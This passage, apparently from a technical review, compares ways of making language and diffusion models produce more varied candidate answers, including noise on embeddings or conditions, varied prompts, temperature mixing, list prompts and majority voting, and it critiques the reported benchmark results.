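$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x) - f^*,\, 0)\big]$$

The search favours vectors that look good or whose scores are very uncertain. It works poorly with thousands of dimensions, so the program searches a random 50-dimensional slice of the space. The program stops when the score settles or after four rounds. On GSM8K, 95 per cent of searches ended within two rounds.

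The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without worked examples, as percentages of questions answered correctly, were:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | StrategyQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, temperature 0.4 | 73.0 | 25.7 | 79.1 | 64.7 |
| Self-consistency, temperature 0.6 | 73.6 | 24.5 | 76.1 | 59.9 |
| Self-consistency, temperature 0.8 | 65.0 | 21.8 | 69.6 | 54.4 |
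| Soft Reasoning | 79.4 | 28.2 | 88.2 | 67.2 |

Soft Reasoning's lead over the best self-consistency result on GSM8K shrank from 5.8 points to 3.2 when the prompt included eight worked examples. Soft Reasoning makes extra calls to check the candidates, which self-consistency doesn't, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. Removing the verifier's part of the score reduced GSM8K accuracy to 76.8 per cent, still above self-consistency.

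Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Zhu and colleagues altered and optimised more tokens, from 79.4 per cent with only the first token to 75.0 with the first two and 52.2 with 20. They describe the method as needing no access to the model's internal parameters, but a developer must still be able to read an embedding and insert an altered one, which ordinary text APIs don't allow.

### Training a model to respond to noise

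An ordinary model has not learned to use a random vector, but training might teach it to produce a different valid answer for each one.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used random text as the noise in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. In their method, *seed-conditioning*, every training example begins with a meaningless random string, and the user supplies a new string for each output. They tested it on small artificial tasks that require some planning. In one, the model had to name two "children" in a hidden network and then the "parent" they share. The model had to choose the parent before naming the children, much as someone writing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" has to think of the punchline before the question.

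The score was the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Models with random prefixes produced varied, original outputs even with greedy decoding, which otherwise gives the same output every time. They scored about as well as models sampled with temperature, and better in some conditions.

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that temperature makes the model's task harder because the model has to process many possible plans at once and blend them to compute the first token's probabilities. With a seed, it could select one plan and then compute the tokens for that plan alone. This is a conjecture, and the tasks they tested are far simpler than writing a story or a proof. The result also depends on the training. A random string in the prompt of an ordinary chatbot is closer to the nonsense verse that Wang and colleagues tried, which helped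 in some tests but not in others.

*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to realistic tasks. It pairs each training prompt with several correct answers, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. For mathematics and code, it starts from a pool of answers and repeatedly selects the one with the most features not yet covered, such as new sequences of tokens. During both training and generation, it also adds a little Gaussian noise to the embeddings of *special tokens*, the markers that structure a prompt, and leaves the user's words intact. The aim is for different noise to lead the model to different valid answers.

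It isn't obvious why training would teach a model to use the noise to select an answer. The program draws the noise and the training answer independently, so the noise doesn't help predict the answer. Suppose a prompt has two equally common answers. A model that ignores the noise and gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 (lower is better). If the model instead uses the noise to put 0.9 on one answer and 0.1 on the other, its average loss rises to 1.20, because half of the time it puts 0.9 on the wrong answer.

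Xu and colleagues argue that a selector would reach the same loss as a model that ignores the noise, but this example contradicts that claim. They acknowledge that ignoring the noise is an optimal solution, and they attribute the selector behaviour to the limited number of training steps. The experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the model learns a selector.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write stories and generated 30 for each of 100 prompts. Two language models judged quality on a scale of 0 to 100, and the diversity score measured how much the stories for one prompt differed in meaning:

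| Training answers | Noise in training | Noise in generation | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary | No | Yes | 33.4 | 40.5 |
| Selected for variety | No | No | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Selected for variety | Yes | No | 37.7 | 45.4 |
| Selected for variety | Yes | Yes | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Most of the extra diversity came from the training answers. With those answers, adding noise both during and after training raised diversity by only 1.3 points but quality by 9.2. Noise that selects among equally good answers should raise diversity more than quality, so something else must explain the quality gain. Turning the noise off after training lowered both scores. This is consistent with noise acting as a selector, but a model trained only on noisy markers might also do worse with clean ones. The second row again shows that noise lowers quality in a model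 not trained for it. Across the study's two models and two writing benchmarks, such noise raised diversity but reduced quality by about 3 to 6 points.

The evidence from mathematics and code is weaker. The Llama-3.1-8B base model solved seven of the 30 AIME 2024 problems within 64 attempts after training with varied answers and noise, compared with five after training with varied answers alone. On HumanEval, with 256 attempts, the model trained with noise solved 95.1 per cent of problems and the one without solved 93.3. On MBPP, the model trained without noise did slightly better, solving 91.5 per cent against 91.0. The method also needs several good answers per prompt and a noise level chosen separately for each kind of task.

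### Noise on an image prompt

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, offer more control over when the input is noisy. They read the *condition*, such as an encoded text prompt, at every step, so a program can add noise to it at the start and restore the original before the image is finished.

The need for this comes partly from *guidance*, a setting that strengthens the influence of the condition. Strong guidance usually improves image quality but makes the images more alike. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, keep the strong guidance and add noise to the condition instead. If $y$ is the encoded condition, the model receives

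$$\hat{y} = \sqrt{\gamma(t)}\, y + s\sqrt{1-\gamma(t)}\, n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The time $t$ runs from 1 at the start of generation to 0 at the end, and $s$ sets the strength of the noise. The schedule $\gamma(t)$ depends on two thresholds:

$$\gamma(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \ge \tau_2 \\ \dfrac{\tau_2 - t}{\tau_2 - \tau_1} & \tau_1 < t < \tau_2 \\ 1 & t \le \tau_1 \end{cases}$$

With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, for example, the model receives only noise in place of the condition until $t$ falls to 0.9. At $t = 0.75$, it receives the condition at 71 per cent of its normal strength plus noise at $0.71s$, and from $t = 0.6$ onwards it receives the exact condition. The image can therefore begin to take shape without the prompt, which then steers the later steps. In most experiments, the program also rescales the noisy condition to its original mean and spread, which makes the results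 more stable but slightly less varied.

At strong guidance, the noise made images much more varied in most tests. *Precision* is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and *recall* is the share of the real images' variety that the generated ones cover. *FID* measures the distance between the two collections as a whole, and lower is better. In each cell, the first number is without the noise and the second is with it:

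| Task | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a given pose (DeepFashion) | 16.36 → 7.73 | 0.90 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.48 |
| Objects of a given class (ImageNet, 256 pixels) | 20.83 → 9.47 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.62 |
| Faces of a given person (ID3PM) | 16.33 → 11.86 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.26 → 0.31 |
| Images from text (Stable Diffusion) | 49.48 → 44.16 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.25 → 0.37 |

The added variety usually came with lower precision, but the images still followed their conditions well. A classifier recognised the requested ImageNet class in 96 per cent of images, down from 98, and the scores for matching a text prompt or pose did not change.

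Weakening the guidance early on without adding noise helped much less, giving an FID of 18.42 and a recall of 0.39 on ImageNet, so the noise contributes something. But the large ImageNet gains also depend on a guidance scale of 5, at which the ordinary sampler does badly. At a scale of 1.5, the same image model has an FID of 2.27 and a recall of 0.57 without noise on the condition. The best result with noise, at a scale of 2, was an FID of 1.70 and a recall of 0.64. A user who doesn't need strong guidance can get much of the variety by lowering the guidance scale.

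### When the noise hides the answer

Noise on the condition failed badly in a task where the output has to match the input pixel by pixel. Gerard and Sullivan (2026), in *Wildfire Spread Scenarios*, wanted a diffusion model to produce several possible maps of where a fire might spread. They tried the CADS approach on street photographs, where the model had to mark regions such as roads and cars. To create several right answers, they included or left out each of four kinds of region at random, which gave up to 16 valid maps per photograph. The results were:

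| Noise factor | Distinct valid maps found | Combined quality and diversity | "Image quality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 0.416 | 0.956 |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.142 | 0.983 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.101 | 0.995 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.078 | 1.000 |

The "image quality" score rose as the results got worse because it only penalises marks in places where no valid map has any. A blank map would score a perfect 1, so the model was probably marking less and less of the photograph.

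Gerard and Sullivan give two explanations. First, the model was not trained on noisy photographs, so it probably couldn't extract much from them. Second, it settles the layout of a map in the first few steps, when the noise hides the photograph. With a text prompt, many different layouts would be acceptable. The first explanation is not enough, because Sadat and colleagues added noise directly to pose images and got good results, though they named conditions with dense spatial detail as an open problem.

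The test was also harsher than a noise factor of 0.10 suggests. The factor multiplies noise whose standard deviation starts at 80, so the noise was initially eight times as strong as the photograph. The printed formula then divides the result by $1 + t^2$, where $t$ starts at 80. This step is meant to restore the input's normal spread, but it would shrink the input almost to nothing. If the code follows the formula, the model would have had almost no information about the photograph in the early steps. The experiment shows that this version fails, but much weaker noise might still work.

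Pushing similar maps apart while the model generates them worked better on the same photographs. It produced 7.0 distinct maps and raised the combined score to 0.596.

### Diffusion models that write text

Some language models also use diffusion. They start with a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps, either across the whole text or one block at a time. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) adapts CADS to these models. In a test on 100 prompts, noise in the early steps mostly changed the meaning of the output, while later noise mostly changed the wording. The paper's method, TAPS, therefore adds noise to the prompt's embeddings early on, reduces it gradually and removes it before the final steps.

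The noisy prompt also has to stay close to input the model can handle. The program rescales the embeddings as CADS does, mixes them with the clean ones and restores each token's vector to its original length. Without these corrections, the outputs were no more varied in meaning, and a quality score for them fell from 7.30 to 6.73.

When LLaDA-8B-Instruct wrote stories, TAPS raised a measure of their semantic diversity from 34.8 to 41.0. GPT-4o's ratings out of 10 for creativity, coherence and writing quality each fell by 0.1 or less, and its rating for relevance to the prompt rose slightly. Diversity rose less with TraDo-8B-Instruct, from 52.2 to 53.8.

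The reasoning tests used five candidates per question at temperature 0.7. The middle column gives the best result from three methods that cut off unlikely tokens:

| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling, pass@5 | Best cut-off method | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 39.2 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 52.4 | 53.7 | 56.7 |

TAPS clearly beat the simpler methods only on programming, where its lead was about five problems out of 164. It also produced more varied correct programs. Correct HumanEval+ solutions shared the same program structure in 58 per cent of comparisons without TAPS and 46 per cent with it.

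*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (Helcig and Jaggi, 2026) independently reproduced TAPS and found that this variety did not help a vote. The test used ten candidates per GSM8K question from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which filled in the whole answer as one block. TAPS increased the share of questions with at least one correct candidate from 67.0 to 69.8 per cent. But the accuracy of a single candidate fell from 54.5 to 50.3 per cent, and the accuracy of the vote barely changed, from 57.0 to 56.8 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TAPS, because only the ordinary candidates had a correction for how the model ends its answers.

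Helcig and Jaggi got much better results from their own method, in which each candidate avoids tokens that others have already chosen for the same position. It found a correct answer for 87.8 per cent of the questions and raised the accuracy of the vote to 71.5 per cent. TAPS draws noise separately for each candidate, so two candidates can still reach the same solution.

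## Comparing varied instructions with temperature

Even if varied instructions beat repeated sampling in an experiment, a higher temperature might have worked just as well. The ordinary samples may have been too alike only because the temperature was too low for the task. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 0.6 for their main results. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of candidates and tries several temperatures. It also needs a measure of diversity, since candidates can vary in some ways but not others.

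### Diversity of words, meaning and method

Take a problem from *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025). In a collection of boxes, 240 are empty, which is 40 per cent of the total, and the other 60 per cent are full of books. How many are full? Three candidates might answer as follows:

- **A:** Let x be the total. Then x = 240 / 0.4 = 600, so 0.6 × 600 = 360 boxes are full.
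- **B:** The empty boxes make up 40 per cent of the collection, which must therefore contain 240 / 0.4 = 600 boxes. The remaining 60 per cent are full, and 0.6 × 600 = 360.
- **C:** If 40 per cent is 240 boxes, then 20 per cent is 240 / 2 = 120, and 60 per cent is 3 × 120 = 360.

A and B use the same method and differ only in wording, so both would fail if that method were wrong. C never calculates the total, so it could still be right if a mistake made A and B wrong.

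Researchers often measure diversity of words by dividing the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words in all the candidates by the total number of pairs. For diversity of meaning, they usually turn each candidate into an embedding and average the similarities between embeddings. For diversity of method, Troshin and colleagues had a language model reduce each solution to its calculations, then divided the number of distinct calculations by the total. A and B contain four calculations in total, two of them distinct, so they score 0.5. Adding C raises the score to four out of six, or 0.67.

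These measures can mislead. In the original version of the example, the third candidate also raises the score to 0.67, even though it uses the same method as A and B, writing the percentages as fractions and getting the last multiplication wrong. Embeddings can be too coarse to capture differences between answers. Strategy instructions clearly reduced the overlap in wording between GPT-4o-mini's MBPP programs, but the average similarity of their embeddings fell only from 0.9997 to 0.9968.

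Varied wording is also a poor guide to varied methods. On grade-school problems, ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 47.9 per cent for diversity of words and 30.7 per cent for diversity of calculations. Samples from Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 33.1 per cent for words and 47.7 per cent for calculations, so the model with more repetitive wording had more varied calculations. No measure of diversity can establish that candidates fail on different questions, so a comparison with temperature also has to report answer quality.

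### Multi-prompt decoding

Heineman, Dou and Xu (2024), in *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt*, compared one prompt with many on three tasks: writing Python programs, simplifying sentences and translating English into Czech. Sentences rarely match word for word, so a vote would not work for the last two. They used *minimum Bayes risk decoding* instead, which picks the candidate that agrees best with the rest of the pool. For a pool $\mathcal{Y}$ and a measure of agreement $u$, it returns

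$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} u(y, y')$$

Suppose a pool contains three translations. The agreement is 0.8 between the first and second, 0.6 between the first and third, and 0.3 between the second and third. The first translation's average agreement with the other two is 0.70, the second's is 0.55 and the third's is 0.45, so the program returns the first. Self-consistency is a special case in which the agreement $u$ is 1 if two final answers match and 0 if they don't.

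For text, Heineman and colleagues measured agreement with LENS and COMET, trained models that normally rate a simplification or a translation against a human-written one. For code, they ran the programs on example inputs and compared the outputs. The varied prompts were mostly paraphrases for code and simplification, and different worked examples for translation. With 20 candidates per programming problem and 100 per sentence, the results included:

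| Task and score | Model | One prompt | Many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval, % solved) | CodeLlama 13B | 43.29 | 48.17 |
| Programming (HumanEval, % solved) | GPT-4 | 81.71 | 82.93 |
| Simplification (LENS) | Llama 2 7B | 75.71 | 80.38 |
| Simplification (LENS) | GPT-4 | 76.47 | 81.56 |
| Translation (COMET) | ALMA 7B | 89.17 | 89.94 |
| Translation (COMET) | GPT-4 | 92.24 | 92.47 |

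On HumanEval, using many prompts helped CodeLlama solve eight more problems but GPT-4 only two more. Heineman and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less because they produce similar candidates whatever the prompt. On programming, the wording of the two pools did overlap much more for GPT-4. But the simplification results don't fit this explanation. GPT-4's pools overlapped more than those of Llama 2 70B, yet GPT-4 gained 5.1 points and Llama only 1.1.

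They also varied the temperature on the simplification task. At low temperatures, many prompts produced more varied wording and better final sentences than one prompt did. Above temperature 1, the single prompt produced equally varied wording and its results improved, but they were still worse than those from many prompts. As the temperature approached 2, both sets of candidates became too noisy and quality fell.

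One example sentence suggests why the two methods gave equally varied outputs that differed in quality. At temperature 0, a single prompt gives only one output, but ten prompts can give ten. When Heineman and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.5, the single prompt's outputs scattered around its most likely sentence, while the outputs of the ten prompts scattered around ten separate centres. The best output for the example came from a prompt that did badly on the test as a whole.

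However, the two methods did not use equally good prompts. The single prompt was picked at random from the bank, whereas the varied prompts had mostly done well on separate data. With 100 candidates, a single prompt scored 74.67 on simplification, random prompts scored 74.91 and the better prompts scored 79.08. Nearly all of the 4.41-point gain came from the quality of the prompts, which probably also explains part of the varied prompts' lead at each temperature. For translation, random prompts alone provided 1.05 of the 1.43-point gain. LENS and COMET were also used both to choose the outputs and to score them, though using many prompts still gave better results on most of the other metrics tested.

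### Combining strategy instructions with a higher temperature

Programming tests avoid the problem of using the same metric to choose answers and to score them. Wang and colleagues generated 100 programs per HumanEval problem with GPT-4o-mini at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. They compared the plain prompt with strategy instructions and with ideas written by GPT-3.5-turbo.

All three methods generally solved more problems as the temperature rose. With each method at its best temperature, strategy instructions beat the plain prompt by 2.6 per cent, and ideas beat it by 1.3 per cent. Raising the temperature alone therefore didn't match the gain from varied instructions, at least within this range, and a developer could use both.

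The differences are small, about four and two problems out of 164. The sweep also stopped at a temperature of 1.4, and the plain prompt might have improved a little more above that. Ahmed and colleagues' test of stated intents supports the same conclusion, because ordinary sampling had a tuned temperature there too and still solved fewer programming problems within ten attempts.

Higher temperatures helped here because a perfect verifier filters out bad candidates. A user who takes a single answer is more likely to get a bad one at higher temperatures. In *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026), the pass rate fell by 2.6 per cent on one model and 2.1 per cent on another when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The higher-temperature setting also raised `top_p` from 0.8 to 0.98 and removed a `top_k` limit of 20, so temperature may not account for the whole drop.

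### Temperature added much less variety to survey answers

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared the methods on simulating surveys, a task with no correct answer. Some researchers do this by describing a person in the prompt and asking the language model how that person would respond. The simulation works only if the answers vary roughly as real people's do.

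Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions from Pew Research Center surveys on a five-point scale, repeating each combination of person and question 50 times at temperature 1. For 57 per cent of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 varied much more, returning its most common answer, 73, in only 11 per cent of calls.

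Temperature can't easily undo such a strong preference. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it answered A in all 200 calls, and A's score was 14.75 points above B's. To turn that gap into a 70/30 split, the temperature would have to be

$$T = \frac{14.75}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17$$

The API's maximum was 2.

Jang and colleagues varied the prompt. For each call, a program randomly chose one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the description of the person. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the survey's. Across 100 questions, the varied prompts reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls.

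On a subset of 13 questions, they also tested each change separately. The error without any change was about 0.48, and it fell by the following amounts:

| Change | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Option order, phrasing and position | 0.106 |
| Option order only | 0.064 |
| Phrasing only | 0.059 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.016 |
| Whitespace, punctuation and a prefix | 0.014 |
| `top_p` of 0.9 | 0.007 |

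The best temperature achieved only about 15 per cent of the gain from the varied prompts. It was the highest one tested, and the error was still falling as the temperature rose, so temperature 2 might have done somewhat better.

To find out why the methods differed so much, Jang and colleagues measured the entropy of the answers to each question. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

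$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that gives five answers equally often has an entropy of 1.61. GPT-4o averaged 0.145 over 20 questions. The changes had these effects:

| Change | Increase in entropy | Reduction in error | Reduction per unit of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts | 0.417 | 0.112 | 0.27 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.069 | 0.015 | 0.21 |
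| Whitespace, punctuation and a prefix | 0.003 | −0.002 | – |

Temperature was nearly as useful as the varied prompts per unit of entropy, but it added only a sixth as much entropy. The estimate of temperature's usefulness is rough because it comes from an error reduction of only 0.015.

When a model gives the same answer for almost every simulated respondent, even meaningless variation could bring its answers closer to the survey results. Jang and colleagues checked for this by comparing simulated Democrats with simulated Republicans, because random noise would tend to blur the gap between the parties. With varied prompts, the model got the direction of that gap right on 76 per cent of questions, up from 64 per cent.

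The changes to whitespace and punctuation hardly affected the answers, including those to open-ended questions such as naming the country's most important problem. On four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, paraphrases raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, and the whitespace and punctuation changes raised it by 0.01. Paraphrases helped most where the answers had been most alike. They reduced variety in the two cases where the answers were already most varied.

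This seems to conflict with the result of Thakur and colleagues, in which extra whitespace turned 11.7 per cent of correct mathematical answers into wrong ones. Output length may explain the difference. A tiny change in an early probability can redirect a long solution, but it rarely changes a short answer that already has a high probability.

### Changing only the first token

Temperature acts on every token, but one early token may decide which approach a solution takes. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, tested this on small models trained with worked solutions. Such training tends to raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large k. They attribute the loss to "forks in the road", where a worked solution takes one of several reasonable routes without explaining the choice. The model learns to commit confidently to a route, even when it is the wrong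 one.

The other routes may still be available from a different starting point. For each candidate, a program picked one of the model's eight most probable opening tokens, with equal chances, and let the model continue normally. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with two high temperatures on GSM8K. The pass@8 results, in per cent, were:

| Model and amount of training | Varied first token | Temperature 1.3 | Temperature 1.6 |
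|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1 pass through the data | 73 | 62 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 8 passes | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| EvoLM-1B, 1 pass | 34 | 26 | 13 |
| EvoLM-1B, 8 passes | 48 | 46 | 42 |

The large leads after one pass mostly reflect how much the high temperatures hurt results, since ordinary sampling did about as well at that stage as varying the first token. After eight passes, varying the first token clearly beat ordinary sampling, but it led temperature 1.3 by at most two points. With 64 candidates, temperature 1.3 was a point ahead in two of the eight comparisons. A well-chosen temperature would therefore have recovered most of the lost coverage in these models.

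Picking evenly among eight opening tokens also amounts to using a very high temperature for the first token and a normal one for the rest. This is close to the fairer test that the study of random soft prompts lacked. The result suggests that randomness helps more at the start of an answer than spread throughout it, but the test didn't vary the instruction.

The opening can matter a lot in somewhat larger models too. Nguyen and colleagues forced different first words on reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1. Depending on the opening, accuracy on mathematics benchmarks varied by up to 20 per cent and response length by a factor of up to 5.8. "Okay" tended to start a long solution in which the model checked its work. One model got 116 when adding 66 and 50 in base 7, but after "Okay" it checked the sum in base 10 and found the correct answer, 146. The extra reasoning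 could also introduce errors. A smaller model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when its answer began with "The", but after "Okay" its reasoning led to Thessaloniki.

### Mixing temperatures

A program can mix candidates from several temperatures in one pool instead of looking for a single best temperature. The earlier inequality for varied instructions also applies here, because its proof uses only each variant's chance of failure. A pool split evenly among several temperatures should fail no more often than pools of the same size that each use one of those temperatures fail on average.

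In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested this on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 1,024 solutions per question at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one at temperature 0. Averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and social reasoning, the combined pool covered 7.3 percentage points more questions than 1,024 solutions at temperature 0.6.

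That comparison gives the mixed pool about 12 times as many candidates. A better test used Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,024 to 13,312 at a single temperature solved no additional problems, while mixing temperatures solved two more. The larger single-temperature pool contained some new correct answers, but GPT-5 read the solutions and judged that the model had guessed. A correct guess is plausible because every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000.

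Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe conclude that some hard questions are solvable only at certain temperatures. Their worked example is less convincing than the test with 13,312 candidates. On one AIME problem, two of 1,024 solutions were correct at temperature 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, the chance of seeing no success at 0.9 would still be about 14 per cent:

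$$\Big(1 - \frac{2}{1024}\Big)^{1024} \approx 0.14$$

With many problems and 12 temperatures, such gaps will often appear by luck.

With ten or twenty candidates, mixing temperatures makes little difference, because the questions solved with so few are mostly easy ones that the models could answer at any temperature tested. The mixture didn't do noticeably worse than a single temperature, so it may be a reasonable default for users who don't know which temperature to choose.

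Another way to get varied candidates is to have the model reason in different languages. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that pooling samples from several thinking languages raised the limit on how diverse a model's outputs could be and widened the range of cultural knowledge and values in them.

### Asking for several answers at once

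With either temperature or varied instructions, the model normally generates each candidate in a separate call, without the other candidates in its context. Asking for several different answers in one prompt makes repeats less likely, as it does for paraphrases.

Troshin and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on GSM8K. *Parallel* sampling is the usual method of independent calls. In *enumeration*, the model lists several solutions in one output. In *iteration*, each new call includes the solutions so far and asks for another. The temperature was 0.6 throughout. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

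| Method | Usable solutions per question | Different word pairs | Different calculations | Questions with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 4.23 | 44.5% | 34.7% | 93% |
| Enumeration | 2.81 | 73.1% | 64.1% | 91% |
| Iteration | 4.87 | 63.4% | 79.8% | 92% |

Enumeration and iteration gave more varied solutions but solved slightly fewer questions. Parallel sampling solved the most questions with all five models tested. The largest gap was with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, where enumeration solved 79 per cent and parallel sampling solved 94 per cent. Some of the losses came from answers that the program couldn't read.

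The diversity scores favour enumeration, because they tend to be higher for smaller pools. Five identical solutions would score about 20 per cent, and two identical ones would score about 50. Enumeration returned fewer solutions because the prompt didn't specify a number. Iteration didn't have this advantage, since it returned more solutions than parallel sampling did. GSM8K is also a poor test of whether variety helps, because these models already got about 90 per cent of their solutions right.

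*Verbalized sampling* is enumeration in which the model also gives a probability for each answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed it in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) to counter what they call typicality bias: the people who rate answers for post-training tend to prefer familiar text, so the model learns to produce it. An example prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The most typical reply to a request for one joke may be a particular joke, but a typical reply to this prompt contains five. A program then draws one joke from the list according to the probabilities. For best-of-n, a program would keep the whole list and could ignore the probabilities.

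It's doubtful that the probabilities add much variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for a list, and measured how much of the range of possible answers each prompt covered. The scores after up to 100 answers, in per cent, were:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| List with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
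| Plain list, as a system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| List with probabilities, as a system prompt (the original method) | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Mentioning probabilities in the request helped in three of the four comparisons, but the original method still covered less than a plain list requested in an ordinary prompt. For GPT-4o, the request's placement mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities.

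Probabilities are more useful when the aim is to estimate how a population would answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the whole distribution of survey responses in a single call, without describing any individual. The error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for 100 simulated people and 0.36 for the same people with varied prompts. Verbalized sampling had an error of 0.23, statistically indistinguishable from that of their method.

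Enumeration takes little compute for short answers, because the model reads the question and does any initial reasoning only once for the whole list. It is less suitable for long programs or proofs, because the output becomes very long, the model can't write the candidates in parallel, and misreading the question at the start can ruin all of them. For these tasks, a program can instead ask for a list of short ideas and develop each one in a separate call, as in the methods that inject ideas or plans.

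Repeating the same list request may also produce few new answers. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o in ten separate calls to list 20 random draws from a given distribution, the proportions were nearly right, but the order was almost the same each time. For a fair coin, the model tended to alternate between heads and tails. A program that needs more answers than fit in one list should therefore include the earlier answers in the next request or change the request.

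## Choosing an answer from a mixed pool

The value of a varied pool depends on how a program picks the final answer from it. With a perfect verifier, one correct candidate is enough, so any instruction with some chance of producing one can help. In a vote, the correct answer needs more votes than any wrong answer, and a new instruction can add votes for correct or wrong answers. According to Wang and colleagues, as the number of candidates grows, best-of-n with a perfect verifier eventually succeeds on any question where the correct answer has a probability above zero, while a vote succeeds only where the correct answer is the most probable one.

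More candidates can therefore make a vote less accurate. If each candidate has a 40 per cent chance of being right and a 45 per cent chance of making one particular mistake, a vote among 40 candidates is right about 37 per cent of the time, and a vote among 400 only about 14 per cent. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that voting became less accurate with more than 15 candidates on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

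### Two voting cases

If a program takes equal numbers of candidates from $K$ variants, each answer's expected share of the votes is the average of its probabilities under the separate variants:

$$\bar p(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(a)$$

In the first case, variants A and B both give the right answer 40 per cent of the time, but their most common wrong answers differ. The remaining answers are scattered.

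| Source of the votes | Right answer | A's main error | B's main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40% | 45% | 0% |
| B alone | 40% | 0% | 45% |
| Half from each | 40% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

With enough candidates, a majority vote picks the right answer from the mixed pool but a wrong one from any single variant's candidates. With 40 candidates, the vote over the mixed pool is already right about 90 per cent of the time.

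In the second case, A is a good instruction, B is a bad one, and both tend towards the same mistake:

| Source of the votes | Right answer | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50% | 30% |
| B alone | 10% | 60% |
| Half from each | 30% | 45% |

Here A alone does better than the mixture, in which the right answer stays ahead only if A supplies more than 71 per cent of the candidates. With a perfect verifier, the same mixture would do little harm. Ten candidates from A include a right answer 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98.2 per cent for five from each variant.

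The cases differ in whether the variants share their main error. Define a variant's margin as the probability of the right answer, $y^*$, minus that of the most common wrong one. The maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima, so

$$\bar p(y^*) - \max_{a \ne y^*} \bar p(a) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[p_k(y^*) - \max_{a \ne y^*} p_k(a)\Big]$$

The mixture's margin is at least the average of the variants' margins, and equals it when all the variants have the same most common wrong answer. In the first case, the average margin is −5 points and the mixture's is +17.5. In the second, both are −15.

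So if every variant would win the vote alone, the mixture will win too. But best-of-n guarantees that a mixed pool fails no more often than its variants do on average, and voting does not. With many candidates, the result of a vote depends only on the sign of the margin. In the second case, the mixture gets the question wrong even though one of its two variants gets it right on its own.

Examples from Zhou and colleagues show that when answers to the original wording are pooled with answers to a real paraphrase, the vote can pick either the right answer or a wrong one. In the electricity bill problem, an even mixture of the two would give the right answer at least 47.5 per cent of the votes and the mistake at most 42.5. On an algebra question about cyclic groups, GPT-3.5 chose one wrong option 95 per cent of the time with the original wording and the right option half of the time with a paraphrase.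 The right option won the vote among the paraphrase's answers, but in an even mixture it would have 27.5 per cent of the votes and the wrong one at least 47.5.

### Why the voting experiments disagree

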